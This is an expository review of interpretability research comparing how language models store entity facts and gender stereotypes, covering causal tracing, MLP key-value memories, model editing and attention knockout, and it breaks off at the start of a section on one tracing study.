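# Are stereotypes stored in language models the way facts about entities are, or spread across the network?

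## What is the difference between a stored fact and a stereotype in a language model?

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each word that could come next. Its knowledge comes from training, in which developers adjust its numerical weights, often billions of them, until its predictions fit a very large body of text. Whatever the model can later reproduce about the world has to be somewhere in those weights. Some of it concerns particular things, so after "The Eiffel Tower is in", a competent model puts most of its probability on "Paris". The model also learns associations about kinds of people. After "The nurse said that", language models have tended to favour "she" over "he", although nothing in the sentence indicates the nurse's gender.

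If a stereotype is stored as a compact record in the weights, an engineer could find and rewrite it, but if many parts of the network each contribute a little, the same edit will miss most of it. An influential line of research, begun around 2020, places facts about entities in the middle feed-forward layers. Researchers disagree about whether stereotypes are stored there too, partly because they use the words "fact", "stereotype" and "distributed" loosely.

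### From a prompt to a probability

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. According to *Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2023), a survey of more than 250 studies, the basic transformer architecture had changed little since 2018. Given the prompt "The nurse said that", the model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of roughly 30,000 to 250,000 entries. It then looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers set during training. At this stage, "nurse" has the same embedding in every sentence.

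The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, usually between ten and a hundred by Chang and Bergen's count. Each layer has two parts. Attention heads move information between token positions, always from earlier positions to later ones in models that predict the next word. The MLP layer, also called the feed-forward layer, processes each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector it receives. Each adds its output to it, so that for token position i and layer l

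h_i(l) = h_i(l−1) + a_i(l) + m_i(l),

where h is the running vector, a the contribution of attention and m the contribution of the MLP layer. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. It does no computing of its own. Every component takes its input from it and adds its output to it, and an addition persists until some later component cancels it. The description has held up: *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) still starts from it and treats the residual stream as the only channel through which components communicate across layers and positions.

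After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector at the last position into a score for every vocabulary entry, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. For the nurse prompt, *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) reports probabilities of about 22.4% for "she" and 3.1% for "he" in a model of that period, with the rest going to other words.

To produce that gap, at least one attention head has to carry information forward from "nurse". The model makes its prediction two positions later, at "that", and the MLP layers there have no direct access to "nurse". The same is true of the Eiffel Tower prompt, so the involvement of attention does not by itself distinguish stereotypes from facts. We still don't know where the association between "nurse" and "she" arises. It could be in the embedding, in the MLP layers at the "nurse" position, in the heads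 that carry the information forward, or in the layers at "that" which receive it.

### The key-value account

An MLP layer consists of two weight matrices with a simple non-linear function between them. Leaving out small constant terms,

MLP(x) = W_out σ(W_in x).

Here x is the input from the residual stream, and σ is a function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Now write k_i for row i of W_in and v_i for column i of W_out. The same formula becomes

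MLP(x) = Σ_i σ(k_i · x) v_i.

Each i is one neuron. The product k_i · x is large when the input points in the same direction as k_i, and the neuron then adds v_i to the residual stream in proportion. So the layer compares its input with stored patterns (the keys) and adds up the content (the values) paired with the ones that match.

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) tested this reading on a trained model in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. The algebra alone proves little, since it also holds for an MLP layer with random weights. They used a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, which was small even for its time. They sampled 160 of its 65,536 keys and collected the 25 pieces of training text that activated each key most. Graduate students then looked for recurring patterns in these texts and found at least one for every key, with an average of 3.6. Keys in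 the lower layers mostly matched surface features, such as a shared last word, while keys in the upper layers more often matched topics, such as television shows.

The evidence about values was weaker. Geva and colleagues converted each value vector into a ranking of vocabulary words and checked whether the top word was the one that followed the training example that most strongly activated the matching key. The words almost never matched in the lower ten layers, and agreement reached 3.5% in the upper ones. That is far above chance (0.0004%) but far too low to suggest that each neuron holds a readable answer.

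In the founding experiment, a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer, and in at least about 68% of cases the layer's top-ranked word differed from the top-ranked word of every individual value in it. The popular idea that each fact is stored in one neuron therefore goes beyond what the experiment found. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) instead treats the whole matrix W_out as the memory. The key is a pattern of activity across many neurons, which the matrix maps to a value vector. The paper's method for rewriting single facts, the rank-one edit, relies on this view.

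The neuron-by-neuron reading is also still in use. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) restates it and compares it with sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to split a model's activations into readable features. As the title indicates, the plain MLP neurons were nearly as interpretable.

Nothing in the formula confines it to facts. A neuron whose key matches "Space Needle" and whose value raises "Seattle" fits it, and so does a neuron whose key matches "nurse" and whose value nudges "she" up and "he" down. A memory of this form can even hold complete probabilities. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) sets out a construction from earlier work in which a single matrix takes the place of the MLP layer:

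W_F = Σ_v Σ_u log π(u | v) w_U(u) w_E(v)ᵀ.

In this sum, v runs over input words and u over possible next words, w_E(v) and w_U(u) are their input and output vectors, and π(u | v) is the probability that u follows v. Given the input vector for v, the matrix returns the log-probability of every next word at once, so it can store a seven-to-one preference.

Components other than MLP layers could also produce stereotypes. Elhage and colleagues showed that the direct path from embedding to output, with no layer in between, tends to approximate how often one word follows another, as "Obama" follows "Barack". They also showed that a model with a single attention layer and no MLP layers learns patterns of the form "A … B C", in which C becomes more likely after B if A appeared earlier. "Nurse … that she" has this form. These were toy models, so they show only what is possible, but that includes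 a stereotype without an MLP layer. Since the architecture allows stereotypes either to be stored like facts or to be spread across the network, any expectation about them has to come from how they differ from facts.

### Entity facts and stereotypical associations

An entity fact is a single statement about one subject, which researchers write as a (subject, relation, object) triple, such as (Space Needle, located in, Seattle). A stereotypical association is a learned skew in a model's output probabilities that links a social group to a trait, job or illness, but doesn't establish whether any individual in the group has it.

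The most obvious difference is scope. A fact is about one subject, while a stereotype covers a whole class, including members who never appeared in the training text. Both can produce the same output. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that completes "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden". The model may have learned that fact about Lindgren, or it may favour "Sweden" after any Swedish-sounding name. To isolate the second process, which they call heuristics recall, they wrote prompts about people with invented names. No training text contains the birthplace of someone who doesn't exist, so a confident answer must come from the class the name seems to belong to. Similarly, a model that favours "she" after "nurse" is drawing on an association with nurses as a class, not a fact about one nurse.

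Facts and stereotypes also differ in whether a prompt has a correct completion. The Space Needle prompt has one, so the model can be marked right or wrong. Both "she" and "he" are acceptable after "The nurse said that", so one can only measure the ratio of their probabilities. Merullo, Smith and colleagues left such associations out of their study of 25 factual relations, *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025), for a related reason. They note that models associate the job of pilot with men, but "pilot" does not map to the word "man" the way "France" maps to "Paris".

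The training evidence also differs. A stereotype probably rests on a vast number of sentences that don't state it, and a fact on sentences that do, though the facts researchers find easiest to study tend to involve subjects and objects that often appear together in training text. Merullo and colleagues counted how often the subjects and objects of a relation occurred together, and asked when a single linear map could take the model from subject to object across the whole relation. Such a map consistently formed once the pairs co-occurred about 1,000 times on average in OLMo-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and about 2,000 times in the older GPT-J. These thresholds are for forming a shared linear map, and a model may well produce a fact it has met less often.

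A better contrast is how directly the training text expresses the association. One can count the passages that mention both France and Paris, but the evidence linking nurses to women is scattered over pronouns, first names, titles and descriptions in sentences about something else. This is the main theoretical reason to expect stereotypes to be more spread out than facts, since training changes whichever weights reduce the error in each of those contexts. It is not a strong reason, because training could equally converge on a compact solution in which a single component adds a general "female" signal at the word "nurse" and all later components use it.

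Finally, one photograph can refute the claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, but one male nurse can't refute a model's tilt toward associating nurses with women, because the tilt isn't a claim about any individual nurse. One can instead check whether the size of the tilt matches the share of nurses who are women in a given population.

### Stereotype, base rate and factual gender

That check requires a base rate, the measured share of a group in a real population. There is a good one for multiple sclerosis. *Population-Based Estimates for the Prevalence of Multiple Sclerosis in the United States* (Hittle, Culpepper and colleagues, 2023) identified 744,781 adults with the disease in insurance records up to 2010, and 564,426 of them (76%) were women. In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2025), OLMo-7B-Instruct wrote 1,000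 short descriptions of patients with multiple sclerosis, and 94% of the patients were women. The paper cites earlier work that found 96% for OpenAI's GPT-4. Both models reproduce the real majority of women but exaggerate it.

Sampling could account for some of the excess. Users often sample words at a "temperature" below 1, which makes the most probable word even more probable, and Ahsan and colleagues used 0.7 when they generated text for their interventions. If a model assigned a probability of 76% to "female" at the word that determines the patient's gender, sampling at 0.7 would yield about 84% women, which still leaves a gap of ten points.

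If a model made 76% of its multiple sclerosis patients women, it would no longer exaggerate their share, but it would still carry a stereotypical association as defined above, and that association would still not establish whether the next patient is a woman. The base rate has the form of an entity fact (multiple sclerosis, share of US patients who are women, 76%). A model could state that figure correctly and still write 94 women in every hundred patients, so the statistic and the tendency to overrepresent women need not be stored in the same weights.

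Factual gender is part of a word's meaning, as in "sister". *GKnow* (Veloso and Schütze, 2026), a benchmark for gender knowledge and gender bias, compares factual and stereotypical gender in identical sentence frames. In "The sister is nice, isn't", "she" follows from the meaning of "sister", whereas in "The nurse is nice, isn't", "she" is a guess. The distinction is less clear for first names such as Mary, which Veloso and Schütze count as factual gender while acknowledging that the inference from a name can be wrong.

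Output probabilities alone are not enough to tell whether a preference comes from a word's definition or from a stereotype. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* reports that, after "The man said that", the same model gave "he" a probability of 31.5% and "she" 2.4%, a ratio of about thirteen to one. For the nurse prompt, the ratio was about seven to one in favor of "she". The first preference follows from the definition of "man" and the second from a stereotype, but in the output they differ only in degree, so researchers have to examine the model's internals.

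Factual gender, such as "sister" being female, is not a fact about a particular entity either, because "sister" applies to every sister, just as "nurse" applies to every nurse. Evidence that a model uses the same components for "nurse" and "sister" therefore does not show that it uses the same components for "nurse" and "Eiffel Tower". Studies compare stereotypes with factual gender much more often than with facts about entities.

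### What "distributed" can mean

Here, a site means one kind of component at one layer and one token position, such as the MLP at layer 18 on the word "nurse". A behaviour is localized if changing a few sites changes it and changing others does not. Researchers use "distributed" more loosely, for situations that look quite different in an experiment.

Many sites may each contribute a little, so that changing one has a small effect and changing a large group has a large one. Ahsan and colleagues saw something similar with patient race. Replacing the activation of one MLP layer shifted race less than it shifted gender, and replacing several neighbouring layers together worked better.

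A behaviour may also be localized to one layer but spread across many of that layer's neurons. Switching off individual neurons will then have little effect, but changing the layer's weight matrix as a whole may work. When Ahsan and colleagues describe gender as "highly localized", they mean localized to a layer, and they don't specify whether it is also localized to particular neurons. An informal note in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* distinguishes two competing strategies behind such "distributed representations", composition and superposition.

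The network may also hold redundant copies of a fact or stereotype. This can mislead researchers because two standard experiments then give conflicting results. Restoring one copy in a corrupted run brings the behaviour back, which makes that site look like where the information is stored. But removing the same copy from a normal run has no effect, because another copy still produces the behaviour.

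Components are entangled if they also carry knowledge one wants to keep, which is a separate question from how localized they are. A single neuron that makes "she" more likely after both "nurse" and "sister" would be completely localized, but switching it off would also weaken the correct association between "sister" and "she". An association spread across forty layers could in principle be free of entanglement, if it had its own direction in each layer. Veloso and Schütze apply the term both to individual neurons and to circuits, which are subsets of components and connections that reproduce most of a model's behaviour on a task.

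### What each hypothesis predicts

The shared-site hypothesis is that a model stores stereotypes in the way the key-value account describes for facts. In that account, middle MLP layers match the word for a job or group at its last token and add the associated content. The spread hypothesis is that stereotypes are distributed across embeddings, attention heads and MLP layers at many depths. Four kinds of experiment provide evidence about which hypothesis is right.

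| Experiment | If stereotypes share the sites of facts | If stereotypes are spread over many sites |
|---|---|---|
| Causal tracing: corrupt the subject word, then restore single sites | Restoring a middle MLP layer at "nurse" brings back much of the tilt | No single site restores much; embeddings, heads and late layers all show effects |
| Direct comparison: apply one method to facts and stereotypes in the same model | The two maps of important sites largely coincide | The maps differ in layer, token position or kind of component |
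| Ablation: switch components off | Losing a few middle MLP sites removes the tilt; losing others does not | The tilt shrinks gradually as more components go |
| Editing: rewrite one weight matrix | One edit changes the tilt and holds under rephrasing | An edit works on the exact wording and fails elsewhere, or has to cover many layers |

The right-hand column assumes many small contributions. If the model instead stored redundant copies of an association, tracing results would match the left-hand column and ablation results the right. The table omits collateral damage because entangled components would cause it under either hypothesis. The editing row is the weakest of the four because an edit may override an association without changing the weights that produced it.

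A mixed arrangement is also possible, in which the network retrieves information about the group in one place and turns it into an answer in another. In the nurse prompt, MLP layers at "nurse" might add a signal for "female", attention heads might carry it to "that", and late layers might convert it into a pronoun. Tracing would then find two clusters of important sites, and each could be cited as evidence for a different hypothesis. Facts probably work in stages as well. Meng and colleagues proposed that middle MLP layers retrieve properties of the subject and that attention at higher layers copies them to the last token. We should therefore expect late activity in a stereotype prompt under either hypothesis, and to tell them apart we need to measure how much of the bias is already present at the subject word.

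Ahsan and colleagues took the MLP activation for "Male" from the sentence "The patient is Male" and inserted it into a prompt asking for a patient description. They inserted it at layer 18, on the last token of the prompt's subject, the disease name. When they at least doubled the activation's strength, every patient described was male, so later layers evidently get the patient's gender from that position. But the inserted activation came from a different sentence, so this result does not show which weights had originally linked multiple sclerosis to women.

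## How firmly are entity facts tied to middle MLP layers?

Comparing stereotypes with facts only helps if we know where models store facts. The usual answer is the middle MLP layers, and most of the support for it comes from causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues developed in 2022. Causal tracing measures activations, the numbers a model computes while processing a prompt, but people often cite it as evidence about weights. Much of the later dispute comes from confusing activations with weights.

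### Causal tracing step by step

The procedure puts one prompt through the model three times. Take "The Space Needle is in downtown", where the correct completion is "Seattle".

In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally. The experimenter saves the activations at every layer and token position and records the probability the model assigns to "Seattle".

In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens before the first layer. The rest of the prompt is intact, so it still indicates that a place name should follow, but the model has lost most of the information about which one. Meng and colleagues used noise three times as large as the normal spread of the embeddings. Much weaker noise hardly changed the answer, which left too small an effect to trace.

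The restored run repeats the corrupted run, except that the experimenter replaces the activation at one chosen site with the one saved from the clean run. The model computes everything after that point as usual. If "Seattle" becomes likely again, the restored activation carried enough information about the subject to recover the answer.

Two differences summarize the result for an answer o:

total effect = P_clean(o) − P_corrupted(o)

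indirect effect of a site = P_restored(o) − P_corrupted(o)

Here is an example in which all the probabilities are invented.

| Run | Probability of "Seattle" (invented) | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 80% | |
| Corrupted | 10% | |
| Corrupted, layer 15 restored at the last token of "Space Needle" | 52% | 42 points |
| Corrupted, layer 15 restored at "is" | 11% | 1 point |

Restoring the first site recovers 42 points of the 70-point total effect, or 60%. An experimenter repeats the restoration at every layer and position and averages the results over many facts to map where the information is during processing.

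Such maps are easy to over-interpret. The residual stream carries content forward, so restoring layer 14 may bring back the same content as restoring layer 15, and the indirect effects of different sites don't add up to the total effect. The clean vector at layer 15 also contains whatever the earlier layers added to it, so a peak there doesn't mean the weights of layer 15 hold the fact.

### What Meng and colleagues found

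Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model from 2019, completed correctly. Corrupting the subject lowered the average probability of the right answer from about 27% to about 8.5%. Restoring one vector, at layer 15 on the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points, nearly half of the total effect. The group of important sites around this early position was the new finding. A second group appeared in the last layers at the end of the prompt, which was expected because the model produces its prediction there.

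They then restored only the MLP outputs or only the attention outputs. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered 1.6. At the end of the prompt, attention mattered more.

According to an appendix, restoring the output of a single MLP layer generally had a negligible effect, so the 6.6 points come from restoring ten consecutive layers at once, centred on layer 17. Even the founding experiment therefore localized facts only to a band of layers covering about a fifth of the network's depth.

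A further experiment gives better evidence that the MLP layers in this band do something specific. Meng and colleagues held the MLP outputs at the subject token at their corrupted values, then restored clean vectors as before. Restoring the lowest layers now had very little effect, while restoring higher layers worked about as well as before. Holding the attention outputs fixed instead produced no such change. So the clean vector in a low layer identifies the subject, but the model needs the MLP layers above it to turn that into something it can use to answer.

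Facts vary a good deal around these averages. When Meng and colleagues picked the best ten-layer band for each prompt separately, restoring it raised the probability of the right answer to 23.6% on average, close to the 27% for uncorrupted prompts. The best fixed band raised it to only 15.0%. Some of that gap must come from choosing the maximum of many noisy measurements, but probably not all, because the decisive token also varied between prompts. For the headquarters of "Mitsubishi Electric", it was "Mitsubishi" rather than the last word. For the place where Madame de Montesson died, it was "Madame", which looks more like a guess from a French title than a memory of her. Saynova and colleagues have shown that fact datasets mix the two.

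The overall pattern also appeared in GPT-J (28 layers) and GPT-NeoX (44 layers), though the peaks fell at different depths and early attention seemed to play a larger part. Based on these results, Meng and colleagues proposed that middle MLP layers retrieve facts and attention copies them. They also conjectured that a model could store a fact equally well in any of the middle MLP layers, which would mean that facts are not tied to particular layers within that range.

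### Three stages of recall

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied how information moves between these places. They used GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, each with about 1,200 prompts that the model completed correctly.

Their main tool was attention knockout, which blocks attention from one token position to another across a window of layers. When they blocked attention from the last position to the subject in the middle-to-upper layers, the probability of the answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words, which express the relation ("is in downtown"), lowered the probability by 35% to 45%, with the effect at earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore reaches the end of the prompt before information about the subject.

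They also examined what the subject's vector contained by then. They converted it into a ranking of vocabulary words, took the top 50, and counted how many appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. For "Joe Montana", the list in GPT-J included "football", "NFL" and "quarterback". The share of related words rose through the layers to nearly 50%. Setting the outputs of the early MLP layers to zero, ten layers at a time, cut this share by about 88%, while doing the same to the attention outputs cut it by less than 30%.

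This suggests that recall has three stages. Early MLP layers add many of the subject's attributes to its vector, whether or not they are relevant to the prompt. The relation then reaches the last position. Finally, attention heads in the upper layers use the relation to pick out the right attribute.

Attention does more than copy in this last stage. In 68.2% of the prompts, the output of at least one attention layer had the model's final answer as its top word, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers. In those cases the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so the heads must have raised it above hundreds of other words. In 30.2% of these extraction events in GPT-2 XL, and 39.3% in GPT-J, Geva and colleagues found a head whose weights linked a token of the subject to the answer. About 150 heads in GPT-2 XL had such links.

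Reading words off intermediate vectors is only an approximation, and it is less accurate in early layers, but the knockout results don't depend on it. If the account is roughly right, "middle MLP layers" is wrong as a description of where facts are stored, because the MLP contribution starts earlier than the phrase implies and some of the association is in attention weights.

### Tracing does not show where to edit

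If tracing locates stored facts, it should show where to overwrite them. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 652 facts in GPT-J. For each fact, the researchers measured the tracing effect at a layer and used Meng and colleagues' rank-one edit at the same layer to insert a false answer. They scored the edit by how far the false answer's probability rose towards 100%.

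At layer 6, the default layer for editing GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. In a regression, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised that to 94.8%. Many of the facts were traced to layers outside the 4 to 9 range where editors usually work, such as layers 16 to 20, but edits still succeeded.

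The average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so this test left little variation for tracing to predict. Hase and colleagues' other experiments mostly avoid this problem. They added three editing methods and four goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening one. Across all these conditions, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, which left plenty unexplained, but tracing accounted for at most another 3.2 percentage points. The clearest positive relationship between tracing and editing success appeared when they trained the model to give the right answer from a noised subject, a task that imitates tracing and has no practical use.

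Hase and colleagues themselves defend tracing. Tracing shows which activations carry information about a fact during a run, while editing shows where a change to the weights best alters the output, so the two needn't point to the same layers. Since every component adds to the same residual stream, a large enough addition at layer 6 could outweigh what layers 16 to 20 contribute, even if the model normally relies on those later layers for that fact.

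The defence seems right, but it weakens the argument from editing. Meng and colleagues presented their successful edits as confirmation of the tracing result. If the two methods answer different questions, a successful edit shows only that the edited layer can override a fact. The evidence that middle MLP layers take part in normal recall then has to come from tracing and knockout experiments alone. For stereotypes, by the same reasoning, removing a bias by editing a single layer doesn't prove that the bias was in that layer.

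### Grammar localizes in the same way

*What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives reasons to doubt that the sites in the shared-site hypothesis are specific to facts. If they aren't, the hypothesis is less interesting. Niu, Liu and colleagues took a method that other researchers had used to find "knowledge neurons", the few MLP neurons supposed to hold a fact, and applied it to grammar. The method gradually raises a neuron's activation from zero to its normal value and adds up how strongly the probability of the answer responds.

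Niu and colleagues looked for neurons involved in choosing between singular determiners ("this", "that") and plural ones ("these", "those") in BERT, a 2018 model that fills in blanks. They found one plural neuron for every determiner-noun pair with "these" or "those", and one singular neuron for 93% of the pairs with "this" and 75% of those with "that". By their measures, these grammatical patterns were about as localized as facts and were in the same layers.

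Setting such neurons to zero shifted the model's probabilities but reversed at most 5.2% of its choices. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite earlier results in which the same kind of edit succeeded between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and dataset. The neurons clearly contribute to the output, but other parts of the model mostly determine its choices.

Suppressing the plural neuron also made the word "scattered" less likely. Grammar doesn't require a plural noun after "scattered" ("scattered rioting" is correct), but writers mostly use it before one. So a single neuron contributed to both a grammatical rule and a statistical tendency in word use, much like the mixture of factual and stereotypical gender. Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP layers store patterns of word use rather than knowledge.

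Their tests of the rank-one edit support the same conclusion. After an edit that moved Canada's capital to Rome, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome" but still described Ottawa as the capital of Canada when the sentence started with Ottawa. After an edit that replaced "dentist" with "lawyer" as the person to see about a toothache, it still gave "dentist" for "tooth pain". Whether to call the stored pattern "knowledge" is partly a matter of terminology, but the comparison between stereotypes and facts needs a control. A stereotype found in the same MLP layers as facts may only be a learned word association, since grammar can turn up there too.

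### The neurons change with the wording

If a fact is stored in a specific place in a model, that place should be the same however the question is worded. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Knowledge Localization*, using GPT-2 and two open models from Meta, LLaMA2-7b and LLaMA3-8b. For each fact, they took several versions of the same question from ParaRel, a dataset of rephrased prompts, and identified the neurons responsible for each version. They then calculated what share of all these neurons appeared for more than one version.

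The overlap was small. In LLaMA3-8b, the same 77% of facts were inconsistent by all three localization methods, meaning that their overlap fell below a fixed threshold. The figure was 55% for LLaMA2-7b and 42% for GPT-2. These percentages depend on the threshold, but overlap was low even for the facts that passed. With one of the methods, the "consistent" facts in LLaMA3-8b had an average overlap of only 0.16.

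Low overlap could also mean that the localization methods are unreliable. Agreement among three of them is weak evidence against this, because all three belong to the same family and may share the same errors. Chen and colleagues therefore ran an independent check in which they erased the neurons found for one wording of a fact and tested the other wordings. In LLaMA3-8b, the effect on other wordings scored 0.30 for consistent facts and 0.04 for inconsistent ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. Erasing the neurons for all wordings of an inconsistent fact at once raised the score to 0.40, but it also increased the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts ordinary text, by 105%.

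Chen and colleagues propose that neurons are tied to a query rather than to a fact, and that attention selects among them. Their evidence is that weakening the strongest attention scores for a query lowered the activation of that query's neurons and left other neurons largely unchanged.

Their result is strong evidence against the idea that a few neurons store each fact. It is weaker evidence against Meng and colleagues' claim, which concerns whole layers, because different wordings could activate different neurons in the same band of layers. If a stereotype's neurons change when the sentence changes, that does not distinguish it from most facts in LLaMA3-8b.

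### Several routes to the same fact

The studies so far mostly used models that are now old. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (June 2026), Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg studied which layers of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B have to process the subject before the model can give the right answer. They used 2,000 facts for each model.

For a prompt such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", Hochman and colleagues first copied the subject's vectors from one layer into all the layers above it, and looked for the lowest layer at which the model still answered "German". On average this was layer 4.6 of 32 in Llama and layer 8.0 of 36 in Qwen. Above that layer, the model can answer without further processing at the subject's position. This fits Geva and colleagues' first stage, though these layers are better described as early than middle.

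Next they looked for layers they could leave out. They fed each candidate layer only the output of the previous candidate and gave the layers in between activations from a prompt about a different person, such as Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", it did not need the layers in between. The smallest sets of layers this search found averaged 5.9 steps in Llama and 8.0 in Qwen, counting the embedding as a step, so retrieving a typical fact took more than one layer.

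The word "distributed" in the title has good support, in the sense that several layers must each contribute. The title also uses "non-contiguous", which describes Qwen, where 78.6% of the paths skipped at least one layer, much better than Llama, where only 33.1% did. The evidence for "redundant" comes from a second search that allowed paths to end later in the network and found a different working path for 80.1% of the facts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen. These alternative paths were longer and ended much deeper, around layer 14 in Llama and layer 18 in Qwen.

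Hochman and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether a model uses the alternative paths when nobody is interfering with it. How deep the paths reached also depended on the method. When the skipped layers received a copy of the correct subject's earlier vector instead of another person's activations, the alternative paths in Llama ended around layer 18. The experiment is therefore better evidence of spare capacity than of duplicate copies in everyday use. Even so, a model that loses one path might recover the fact by another. Hochman and colleagues also suggest that spare capacity could help explain Hase and colleagues' result. An edit may work by disrupting a step that the model needs, whether or not the fact is stored there.

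Their experiment treats each layer as a unit, so it doesn't separate MLP layers from attention. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) compares the two and reports a difference between model families. Early MLP layers played the key role in GPT-style models, as in the older studies, but factual associations were more concentrated in attention in Qwen-based models. If this holds up, the kind of component that stores facts depends on the model, and we can't infer where Qwen stores stereotypes from where GPT-2 XL stores facts.

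Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) offer a rival theory of what the MLP layers do. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, they prove that a small transformer can store facts in its subject embeddings. Each embedding is a sum of vectors for the subject's attributes, one per relation, and the MLP only selects the attribute for the relation in the prompt. For N subjects with R relations each, the embedding dimension and MLP width need to grow only in proportion to R log N, whereas their own key-value construction needs an MLP whose width grows with N × R.

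Small models trained on artificial facts learned this kind of solution on their own. In the most telling test, researchers froze the trained MLP and gave the model new subject embeddings for an entirely new set of facts. The same MLP retrieved the new facts correctly, so the old facts could not have been stored there.

Large pretrained models probably don't work exactly like this. Geva and colleagues found far fewer related words in GPT-2 XL's subject embeddings than in its later subject vectors, so the layers in between must add many of them. Ravfogel and colleagues allow for this, and suggest that the same structure may form at intermediate layers, especially for names made of several tokens. Their result still shows that an MLP can be necessary for recalling a fact without containing it, and many of the experiments establish only that the MLPs are necessary.

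### What a stereotype has to be compared with

Many facts share a pattern of sites in the network, rather than each having a separate location. In the most closely studied models, early-to-middle layers build up information at the subject's tokens, mostly through MLP layers in the GPT family, and attention later moves the relevant part to the end of the prompt. The exact layers vary with the fact, the neurons involved vary with the wording, and the balance between MLP and attention appears to vary with the model family.

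This makes it harder to show that stereotypes are more distributed than facts. If no single MLP layer can restore a stereotype, if it survives the loss of a few neurons, or if it needs attention to reach the output, it is still behaving like a fact. To show a real difference, a stereotype would have to depart from the pattern that facts follow in the same model. For example, a strong bias might already be present in the embedding of "nurse", or a bias might arise mainly at the end of the prompt, with little contribution from the word for the group.

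## Does causal tracing place stereotypes at the same sites?

Three research groups have traced stereotypes with the method that Meng and colleagues used for facts, and they found broadly similar sites. In every model they tested, MLP layers at the word for the job or group matter, and so do other sites near the end of the prompt. The clearest difference is that the MLP layers that matter for stereotypes often come before the middle layers usually credited with facts. It is less clear that the stereotypes cause this difference, because the experiments corrupted different words, restored different amounts of the network and measured bias in different ways.

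### Occupations in LLaMA

Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2023), in *Debiasing Algorithm through Model Adaptation*, studied LLaMA, a family of open models from Meta. Each of their prompts began a sentence about someone in a given profession, such as "The lifeguard laughed because", and they measured the gap between the probabilities of "he" and "she".

That gap mixes several things. LLaMA leans slightly towards "he" after any profession, and some job words, such as "waitress", have a gender by definition. To separate these influences from stereotypes, Limisiewicz and colleagues took ratings that earlier researchers had collected for each profession and fitted the equation

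y = a_s x_s + a_f x_f + b.

Here y is P(he) − P(she), x_s is the profession's stereotypical gender and x_f is its factual gender. Both ratings run from −1 (female) to 1 (male). "Lifeguard", for example, has a factual rating of 0 and a stereotypical rating of 0.6. The coefficient a_s measures how strongly the model's pronouns follow the stereotype, a_f measures how strongly they follow factual gender, and b measures the general lean towards "he". In the 7B model, a_f was 0.320 and a_s was 0.235. If factual gender is held fixed, this value of a_s means that going from the most female stereotype to the most male one raises y by about 47 percentage points.

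For the tracing, they added noise to the profession's tokens, restored the output of one MLP layer at one token position, and fitted the equation again. A high a_s means that restoring that output brings back the stereotype, and a high a_f means that it brings back factual gender. None of the other tracing studies separates these two effects.

The equation fitted best in two regions of the 32-layer model: layers 0–5 at the profession and layers 18–25 at the last token of the prompt. The paper's abstract mentions only the higher region, describing "mid-upper" MLP layers as the most prone to convey bias. Limisiewicz and colleagues focused their edits on that region partly because it seemed to carry less factual gender, and because they expected it to generalize better to new professions. Neither reason makes the early region less important to the model. By layer 18, attention may already have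 moved a gender signal from the profession to the last token, where the MLP layers would then turn it into a pronoun.

Restoring attention outputs or whole layers gave effects spread over more positions and depths. Limisiewicz and colleagues infer that these components mostly reflect bias from the MLP layers. That inference is weak, because we would expect the same pattern if stereotypes were spread across the network. The larger LLaMA models, with up to 80 layers, gave similar maps. Across all sizes, the important MLP layers lay in roughly the lowest 15% of the network and between 65% and 93% of the way up.

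### The same models that Meng and colleagues used

Cai, Cao and colleagues' *Locating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) is the closest match to the work on facts. They traced 1,000 sentences such as "The nurse is crying because" in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, and restored MLP or attention outputs ten layers at a time, as Meng and colleagues had done.

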